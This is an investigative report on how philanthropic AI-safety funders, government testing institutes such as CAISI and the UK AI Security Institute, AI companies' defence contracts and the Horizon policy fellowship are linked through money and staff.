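In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Pentagon (through its AI office and the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency), and the National Institutes of Health.

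The members lend CAISI specialists and equipment. Together they develop new tests, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The work covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

CAISI also gives these agencies a way to test the companies' models. In 2026 it made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies may join through TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing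 in classified settings. NSA staff could therefore examine a company's model before its release, although neither NIST nor Digital Watch identifies a test in which they did.

Philanthropists are linked to CAISI mainly through testing methods. Coefficient Giving reports that it funded tests of models' biological and cyber abilities that national AI safety institutes later adopted. CAISI also adopted a common format from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, for recording test results. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of results, so the grant does not explain why CAISI chose the format. If CAISI uses such methods in TRAINS, work that philanthropists supported will reach the Pentagon and the NSA without either having a contract with the researchers.

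### The British institute, GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's civilian technology department, does similar work. The institute says it tests leading models before their release and informs British and allied policymakers about risks. It has closer documented ties to an intelligence agency than CAISI does, because a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led it for part of 2025 and 2026. GCHQ is roughly equivalent to the NSA and includes the National Cyber Security Centre.

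According to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would work with the national security community. Its partners would include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Kyle said the new name reflected what the staff had always prioritised.

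Another partner was the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched with £8.22 million to improve Britain's cyber defences. Sims, writing in Security Matters magazine, lists the institute as a contributor alongside the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory.

Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director in 2025. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. At GCHQ, Beaumont had worked on understanding threats from AI and on getting the intelligence community to adopt it faster, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His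 successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the prime minister on AI and led the work to create the institute, according to *Henry De Zoete*.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that the most advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security. Kyle's statement, by contrast, described the purpose as finding out whether models could help people make weapons, attack computer networks or commit crimes.

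The two purposes are hard to separate in practice, because a test that shows whether a criminal could use a model for hacking also shows an intelligence agency how useful the model would be to its own hackers. Kyle's statement does not mention military use of the results, and a partnership alone does not prove there is any.

Of the six groups, METR comes closest to having received money from an intelligence agency, because the institute is one of its donors. But the institute is a civilian body, and METR does not give the date or amount of the funding. There is no sign that GCHQ supplied the money or chose METR.

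Philanthropists have also paid to protect the institute. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety policy. Founders Pledge feared that government support for the institute had weakened and that ministers could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build.

### Staff moves in both directions

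Paul Christiano is the best-known person to move from a funded group to one of the testing bodies. He founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which set up TRAINS seven months later. Open Philanthropy made its grants to his centre in 2022, before the institute existed, so it could not have made them with his appointment in mind.

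Geoffrey Irving moved the other way, from chief scientist at the British institute to co-founder of Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. Resolution said that two more founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute and that others from its alignment team would follow. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematics to how AI models learn. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

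Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Resolution announced no defence contract and no continuing role for its founders in government. It plans to publish its research openly by default, after checking whether anyone could use it to do harm.

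This grant helped to draw experienced researchers out of a public body that needs them, whereas critics of effective altruism usually worry about donors placing people in government. The prospect of such grants may also discourage officials from criticising a funder that could later pay for their own organisation. Nothing on record suggests that this happened with Irving, and the research he now leads is close to what his team did at the institute.

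Tom Reed, a more junior example, tested models at the British institute before their release. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, reports that he then worked at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, before joining 80,000 Hours as a podcast host. All of these moves connect funded groups with the civilian testing bodies. Only Beaumont came directly from an intelligence agency, and he later returned to it.

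### Research that philanthropy and the state paid for together

The clearest case of joint funding is a programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that pays for much of America's university research. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the NSF to regrant to researchers studying how to guarantee that AI systems are safe. If this money counted towards the $20 million that the NSF planned to spend, Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the programme's budget.

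The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered grants of up to $1.5 million. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system and provide strong evidence that the system met that definition. The NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators, which kept the donors from funding their own work through the agency. But as partners in a programme with a defined subject, the donors helped decide what kind of research the government would support.

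The first $10.9 million went to 11 projects at universities and their research institutes, according to NSF. The researchers planned to study self-driving vehicles, power grids, robots and text-generating models. The programme excluded research on protecting AI systems from attackers, the part of AI safety that probably interests defence agencies most.

UK AISI's Alignment Project, which Irving's former team ran, is a £30 million research fund that combines public and company money. It offers grants of up to £1 million, along with computing power and advice from UK AISI researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the project, so a company whose models raise these safety questions is helping to fund the research.

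DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, now has a programme on much the same subjects as those the philanthropists fund. In its AI Action Plan, the White House asked DARPA to work with CAISI and the NSF on understanding what happens inside AI models, controlling them and making them resist attack (DARPA, 2026). Redwood works on control, FAR.AI on resistance to attack and Apollo on the inner workings of models.

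According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the resulting programme, AI Forge, is meant to address national security problems that companies neglect because they see no immediate commercial use in solving them. Eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from the Pentagon attended a workshop in January 2026 to help choose its topics. The programme will also draw on problems raised by the intelligence agencies, and a nonprofit will run its forum (NSF, 2026).

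Some people in AI safety welcome this. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, shared DARPA's call for ideas from universities. Its introduction described the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

There is no documented case of DARPA or its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, funding the six groups. Neither agency appears among the funders that METR, FAR.AI and Epoch AI name. AI Forge's call in June 2026 was a request for information, which an agency issues before it awards money, so it does not show whether DARPA will fund the same people. Overlap is more likely among university researchers, who often hold grants from several sponsors. The acknowledgements in their papers would be the best place to look for it, because two sponsors can fund the same university without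 funding the same researcher.

The table lists the documented funding and government ties of each organisation and joint programme.

| Organisation or programme | Philanthropic funder | Government tie | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Longview, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Audacious Project and others | Money from the AI Security Institute; European AI Office contract; no defence or intelligence body listed | METR |
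| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy, $3.7 million | None in the grant records | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving, over $70 million | None in the grant announcement | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Founders Pledge and others | Tests for the European AI Office; no defence or intelligence body listed | Founders Pledge |
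| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy, $5.2 million | None in the grant record | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, $47.8 million since 2022 | British and EU civilian clients; no defence or intelligence body listed | Epoch AI |
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving, up to $160 million | Three founders from the AI Security Institute | Resolution |
| CAISI | No direct grant on record | Chairs TRAINS, whose members include the Pentagon and the NSA | NIST |
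| AI Security Institute | No direct grant on record | Works with the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre | UK Parliament |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Open Philanthropy, $5 million | The NSF, a civilian agency, runs it | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Forge | None on record | DARPA and the NSF run it with CAISI | DARPA |

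## What money links the funders to OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies to the military?

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board, but no shares. Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, later bought shares in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Both companies have since signed commercial contracts with the Pentagon, and no philanthropy is a party to them.

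### The OpenAI grant and its board seat

OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory when it approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) presents this partnership as more important than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

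The funder reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a laboratory at the frontier would have far more influence than a group that only studied the risks. It also thought it could learn more from working closely with such a laboratory than from backing any one line of research. It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because it thought some discoveries might need to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement.

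The page also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the laboratories most worth getting close to "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". The page does not say whether Dario Amodei and Christiano advised on that choice. Many private foundations would not have published these relationships.

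Some people sympathetic to AI safety objected at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI had little need for the money and that the real benefit was the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had significant other income, and saw this as a point in the grant's favour because OpenAI would not become dependent on it.

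Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Outsiders can't easily tell what he changed there, because directors exert their influence mostly in private discussions. Despite the grant, Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business.

### Who invested in Anthropic

A grant gives the donor no claim on the recipient's future income. Open Philanthropy would earn nothing from its $30 million grant to OpenAI even if OpenAI became the most valuable company in the world. An equity stake is part-ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the company's. A 1% stake in a company worth $1 billion is worth $10 million. If the company's value rises to $100 billion, the stake is worth $1 billion, or somewhat less if the company has issued new shares to others.

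Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) calls Moskovitz a major investor in the round. Neither man's share of the $124 million is public. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested their own money, so it does not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database.

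FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, about four times the size of the company's whole first round. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares to repay customers. Fortune (2025) puts the proceeds at $884 million, but that figure covers only about two-thirds of the stake. The administrators sold the rest later in 2024 for roughly $450 million. FTX no longer has an interest in Anthropic, although its money helped the company at an early stage.

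Those who kept their shares did far better. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). According to Forbes.kz (2026, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером*), the shares have made Tallinn a billionaire, which implies that he still owned a good part of them.

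### What Moskovitz's transfer changed

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, puts its value at $500 million. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and the company's value rose about 4.6 times between then and November. If the $500 million figure dates from that February or earlier, the stake would have been worth at least $2.3 billion in November, before allowing for new shares and any sales.

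The couple made the transfer so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares, according to their spokesman in a New York Times story that Jacobine (2026) partly reproduces in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. If so, the transfer removes the simplest conflict of interest, in which a donor pays for policy research and then gets richer from the policy.

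But the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's share price rises. Coacci writes that its purpose is to reinvest the returns. If it spends them on the couple's usual causes, their future giving depends partly on that price. A fall might then bother them nearly as much as before, if they care more about their philanthropy than their private fortune.

Coefficient Giving has already had to plan around this kind of uncertainty. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it expects more money from Good Ventures and other donors, much of it dependent on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It does not name the assets, but they very probably include Anthropic shares, given the size of the stake and how quickly the funder's expectations changed.

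Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The Washington Examiner describes it as Moskovitz's own charity, which would suggest Good Ventures, but the spokesman has not confirmed that. Good Ventures has no staff, and Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving instead. If Good Ventures holds the shares, the people recommending AI policy grants also advise a foundation whose wealth depends on an AI company. Selling the shares would have ended that connection. Outsiders could better judge how close it is if they knew which nonprofit holds the shares and who decides when to sell them.

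The transfer also could not remove a conflict of interest from decisions made while the couple owned the shares themselves, from 2021 until early 2025. In those years, Open Philanthropy made its last large grant to CSET, both of its large AI governance grants to CNAS and most of its gifts to RAND.

The shares let their owner profit from Anthropic's success but give little control over it. Moskovitz was once a board observer, a role that let him attend board meetings but not vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

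### Karnofsky and the other personal ties

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in early 2025, after he had left Open Philanthropy and spent time at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He was already married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who now also chairs its board. Her brother Dario is the company's chief executive. Karnofsky later led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more powerful models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

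Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, no longer has a say in the funder's grants. His earlier position is harder to assess, because he helped to lead Open Philanthropy for years while his wife was a founder and shareholder of Anthropic, which the funder's AI policy grants might affect. Staying out of the relevant decisions would have dealt with only part of the problem, since his colleagues would still have known whom he was married to.

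Luke Muehlhauser had a more direct overlap, because he sat on Anthropic's board while working at Open Philanthropy. He recommended several of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, including two in 2023 worth $16 million together. He left the board in May 2024 to concentrate on Open Philanthropy. Conflict-of-interest rules exist for cases like this, because a company director has a legal duty to the company and a grantmaker is supposed to consider only the public benefit. Nothing on record shows that Muehlhauser favoured Anthropic in choosing grants.

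Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also included people from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was one of the first trustees and resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano, another of the first trustees, left in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, joined in June 2025. The role gives trustees no shares or stake in Anthropic's profits, but they share responsibility for a company whose industry their think tanks study.

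Far larger sums may soon come from Anthropic's own staff. Transformer cites a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company, and all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, each pledge would be worth about $25 billion, minus any dilution from new share issues. Coefficient Giving and its predecessors have directed about $7 billion in total. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new philanthropy. If so, Coefficient Giving has a reason besides Moskovitz's shares to stay on good terms with Anthropic's leaders.

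Groups that test or criticise AI companies would face the same difficulty if they accepted the money. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI developers. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had published no policy on gifts from the developers' employees. Karnofsky has observed that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

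### The companies' defence and intelligence work

Both companies began openly seeking defence customers in 2024. The table lists their main steps up to the end of 2025, based on announcements by the companies and the Pentagon.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Agrees with Palantir and Amazon to supply its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies |
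| December 2024 | OpenAI | Forms a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Agrees to provide models to the US national laboratories, partly for nuclear security work |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Announces Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Wins a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Wins a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |

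Palantir sells software that helps government agencies search and combine their data. Under the November 2024 agreement, agency staff could use Claude inside that software. Claude ran on Amazon's cloud, in a system approved for information classified up to "secret". The companies expected Claude to help analysts find patterns in large amounts of data and review documents faster. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had an interest in the deal as both a supplier and a shareholder.

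Anthropic adapted the Claude Gov models to those agencies' requests. The models refuse less often when given classified material, and they are better at reading intelligence documents and at languages that matter to national security. Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy in 2024 to let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. Its limits on military use led to an open dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

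The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also funds CNAS, made the July 2025 agreements. Google and xAI received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling, so the office was not singling out a company with ties to effective altruism. The Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling, and had committed just under $2 million when it announced OpenAI's contract. Even the full $200 million would be a tiny fraction of the more than $80 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public.

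No grant described so far paid for any of this work. Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI was due to end in 2020, several years before the company's first Pentagon contract. Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic shares when the company made its agreement with Palantir, so they were part-owners of a defence supplier for a few months. There is no record of Moskovitz asking for the agreement or objecting to it.

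### Do the donors profit from rules their grantees promote?

Critics argue that Moskovitz and other donors make money from their own philanthropy, because they own part of Anthropic and fund groups that promote AI regulation, which holds back Anthropic's rivals. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a version of this charge in 2024, naming Moskovitz in letters to federal agencies. He wrote of "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows in government were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump also accuse the AI safety movement of promoting rules that favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

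The Washington Examiner cites export controls on advanced chips as an example. Ben Buchanan, who came to the Biden White House from CSET, helped design the controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Washington Examiner accepts that ties to CSET do not mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

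The timing counts against profit as the original motive. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk by 2017 and made its first grant for CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. The investment could still have affected later grants.

Chip controls are also a poor way to favour one American company. They make it harder for Chinese developers to compete, which helps OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic. The critics have a stronger case on safety rules. Anthropic has built its reputation on testing and reporting, so requiring them would cost it very little extra. It has also given money to a political group that supports such rules. But OpenAI and Google can afford the same tests, so the rules would mostly threaten smaller companies, which are not Anthropic's main rivals.

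Achieving the donors' stated aims would sometimes cost them money. Moskovitz told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". A real slowdown would probably reduce the value of Anthropic, whose price depends on rapid growth. Public statements are easy to make, though, and he made this one as the shares went on sale. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement works for Anthropic.

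People who want much stricter rules make nearly the opposite accusation. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She said publicly that Coefficient Giving does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, rejects the claim that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose anything that would badly hurt those companies.

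Elmore's complaint and the industry's could both be partly right if the funder prefers moderate rules, which Anthropic can accept and some competitors dislike. The funder would also favour such rules if it simply believed that they work better or are more likely to become law. Comparing the policy proposals that Coefficient Giving has funded and rejected, particularly those that would cost Anthropic most, would help to separate the two explanations. However, the funder publishes the grants it makes but not the applications it rejects.

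## How do people paid by philanthropy come to work inside government?

Nonprofits pay the salaries of some people who work on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy funded the launch of the Horizon Fellowship, the best-known programme that places them. Other experts keep a university job while they work for an agency, which may reimburse the university for their salary, and others leave a think tank for an ordinary government job. Donors fund some of these arrangements and taxpayers fund others, but journalists and politicians often don't distinguish between them.

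### Fellowships, IPA assignments and ordinary jobs

In a sponsored fellowship, which usually lasts a year or two, an outside organisation selects people, pays them and helps them find a host office. The host decides what they work on. In Congress, the host is a member's personal office or a committee. Anyone who works full-time in the Senate on outside pay for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct, and their supervisor must report who is paying them. The House bars members from assigning a fellow work that benefits the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge.

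Executive agencies such as the Defense Department need another legal basis, because federal law generally forbids outsiders to pay officials for doing their government jobs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) provides one by letting an agency borrow an employee from a university, a state or local government or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible extension. The agency and the home employer sign an agreement on duties and costs. The employee normally stays on the home employer's payroll, and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of the salary. A sponsor's "fellow" at an agency may also be on an IPA assignment, which provides the legal basis for the placement.

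During an assignment, borrowed employees answer to federal managers and must obey the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as regular officials. With some exemptions, the law forbids them to work on matters that would directly affect their own finances or those of their home employer. But it does not automatically cover the interests of the employer's donors. Someone from a nonprofit that depends on one foundation could therefore legally work on a policy that matters a great deal to that foundation.

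In ordinary hiring, the government alone pays and supervises the employee, though a donor may have funded the earlier work that made the person employable. For a year, a new federal official must generally stay out of specific cases involving a former employer, unless the agency gives permission.

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship in Congress | The sponsor | The member's office or committee | House or Senate rules |
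| IPA assignment at an agency | The home employer, with full, partial or no refund from the agency | The agency | Federal conflict-of-interest law, which also covers the home employer's interests |
| Ordinary job | The government | The agency or congressional office | Full federal or congressional rules |

Press accounts often treat the first two routes as one. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writes that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". Axios' *Scoop* describes the IPA more accurately, as a way for outsiders to pay some executive branch officials. The act covers executive agencies and a few other bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but not members' offices or committees in Congress. A search of agencies' IPA agreements would therefore miss every fellow in a congressional office,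 and those fellows are subject to the conflict-of-interest rules that Congress writes for itself.

### How Horizon selects and places fellows

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET, a Georgetown think tank founded with Open Philanthropy money. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been an OpenAI contractor, helped to launch CSET and recruit its staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that many candidates knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He wanted to send them somewhere to gain that experience, but few suitable programmes existed.

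Open Philanthropy, which Zwetsloot had got to know through CSET, agreed to support a fellowship on a trial basis. He had never run a nonprofit and did not yet have one, so Open Philanthropy hosted the project and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class of fellows. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the start. He and Joan Gass founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022, and it began its own operations in 2023, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

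Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the selection and training of fellows who will start work in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon wants knowledge of AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology but does not require policy experience. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people working in the field.

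Fellows then spend about two months looking for a host. They choose which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a place, and most get more than one offer. Horizon pays each fellow's salary, and the host directs their work. Recent graduates can go only to think tanks, so the fellows inside government generally have a doctorate or at least three years' experience.

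Horizon will pay most fellows $130,000 a year, up from $105,000 in 2023, plus $17,000 towards benefits. A new senior grade, for people with about 12 years' experience, starts at $190,000, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon tried not to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary, but a senior fellow on $190,000 might well have to take a pay cut to stay in government. The arrangement appeals to congressional offices because they get a full-time specialist without spending any of their own staff budget.

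In 2026 Horizon also ran an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes one-year posts on AI security, national security and cybersecurity. This programme is closer to the work of the defence and intelligence agencies than the original fellowship is, since the original also covers subjects such as public health.

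### Where the fellows have worked

Horizon has placed fellows in the Defense Department and the White House, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post advertising the fellowship on the forum LessWrong. Binghamton University's list of past hosts adds DARPA, the State and Commerce Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Lazzaro's list of agencies with Open Philanthropy-funded fellows in 2023 includes the Department of Homeland Security. These lists show that fellows have worked in the defence establishment, but not how many went to each agency or what they did there.

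The figures for Congress are a little better. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones by autumn 2025. The programme is therefore hard to describe as serving one party, although both parties' offices could still be hearing from people with similar views on AI.

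The programme had placed more than 50 fellows when Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommended it to donors, and by July 2026 Horizon referred to more than 100 fellows and alumni. These totals include people at think tanks such as RAND, Brookings and the Heritage Foundation, who did not work in government during their fellowship.

Horizon also says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles. Some went to the State Department and others to the Defense Department. "Policy" roles here too could include think tank jobs, so the number who became officials is probably lower. Those who did moved from the first route to the third, with taxpayers now paying their wages after a donor paid for their introduction to government.

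### Who pays for Horizon

Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. About 40% of this came from two funders: the Good Ventures Foundation, which gave $11.8 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's lobbying arm, which gave $100,000.

Most of the rest came through charities that host donor-advised funds. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million in 2024 and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy has used both to pay grants it recommends. Its share would stay at 40% if none of that money came from it and rise to about 86% if all of it did. The true figure is probably nearer 86%, because Open Philanthropy started the programme and was funding its first fellows in 2022.

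Horizon has found some other funders. Vanguard Charitable, another host of donor-advised funds, gave $3.4 million in 2024, and the Packard Foundation gave $75,000. The latest filings cover 2024, so they do not show whether Horizon has since become less dependent on its first funder. In June 2026 fundsforNGOs reported that Horizon's income comes from foundations, charities and individuals, and that it accepts no money from governments or companies.

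Horizon also has rules against donors steering its work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it turns down donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. According to its tax return, reproduced by Civic Intelligence, Horizon also applies conflict-of-interest policies when selecting fellows, though the return gives no details. These rules would stop a donor who asked for a fellow to promote a bill, but they matter less to a donor who believes that more AI specialists in government will lead to policies the donor likes.

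### Politico's report and the replies

In October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation of these fellowships. As Lazzaro summarises it, Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was then leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI. His main allies on the subject, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who came directly from OpenAI.

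Politico described the fellows as closely tied to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from addressing more immediate harms with rules that might restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro called the effort covert, which seems too strong because Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants and Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows. Still, few people outside the offices concerned would have known who was paying whom.

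Tim Stretton runs the congressional oversight programme at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He argued that fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write the rules for its own field.

Stretton's description fits Open Philanthropy imperfectly, because it was a grantmaker and did not sell AI, though its main donor, Moskovitz, owned shares in the AI company Anthropic at the time. The rule Stretton proposed would also be difficult to apply. Open Philanthropy took an interest in nearly every part of AI policy, so a strict version would keep its AI fellows from working on AI, which is what offices want them for. The House rule against duties that benefit the sponsor has much the same difficulty, because it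 is much harder to tell when a charity benefits from a safety law than when a weapons maker benefits from a contract.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host decide what a fellow does. Open Philanthropy's spokesman also denied that the funder had a say in the screening, training or placement of fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. He said Horizon's founders had worked at first "as consultants to Open Phil", until they had a legal entity that could pay salaries directly. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was closer to the first class of fellows than to later ones, however much freedom Zwetsloot had in running the project.

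The replies are convincing on whether donors give fellows instructions, but less so on Horizon's influence over who enters government. Nobody has produced such an instruction, and a senator's office has no reason to tolerate one. But Horizon chooses the candidates from whom the hosts pick, and trains them for ten weeks. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views and that some are sceptical of effective altruism. That source may be biased, but some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI, which would be surprising if Horizon selected for belief in them.

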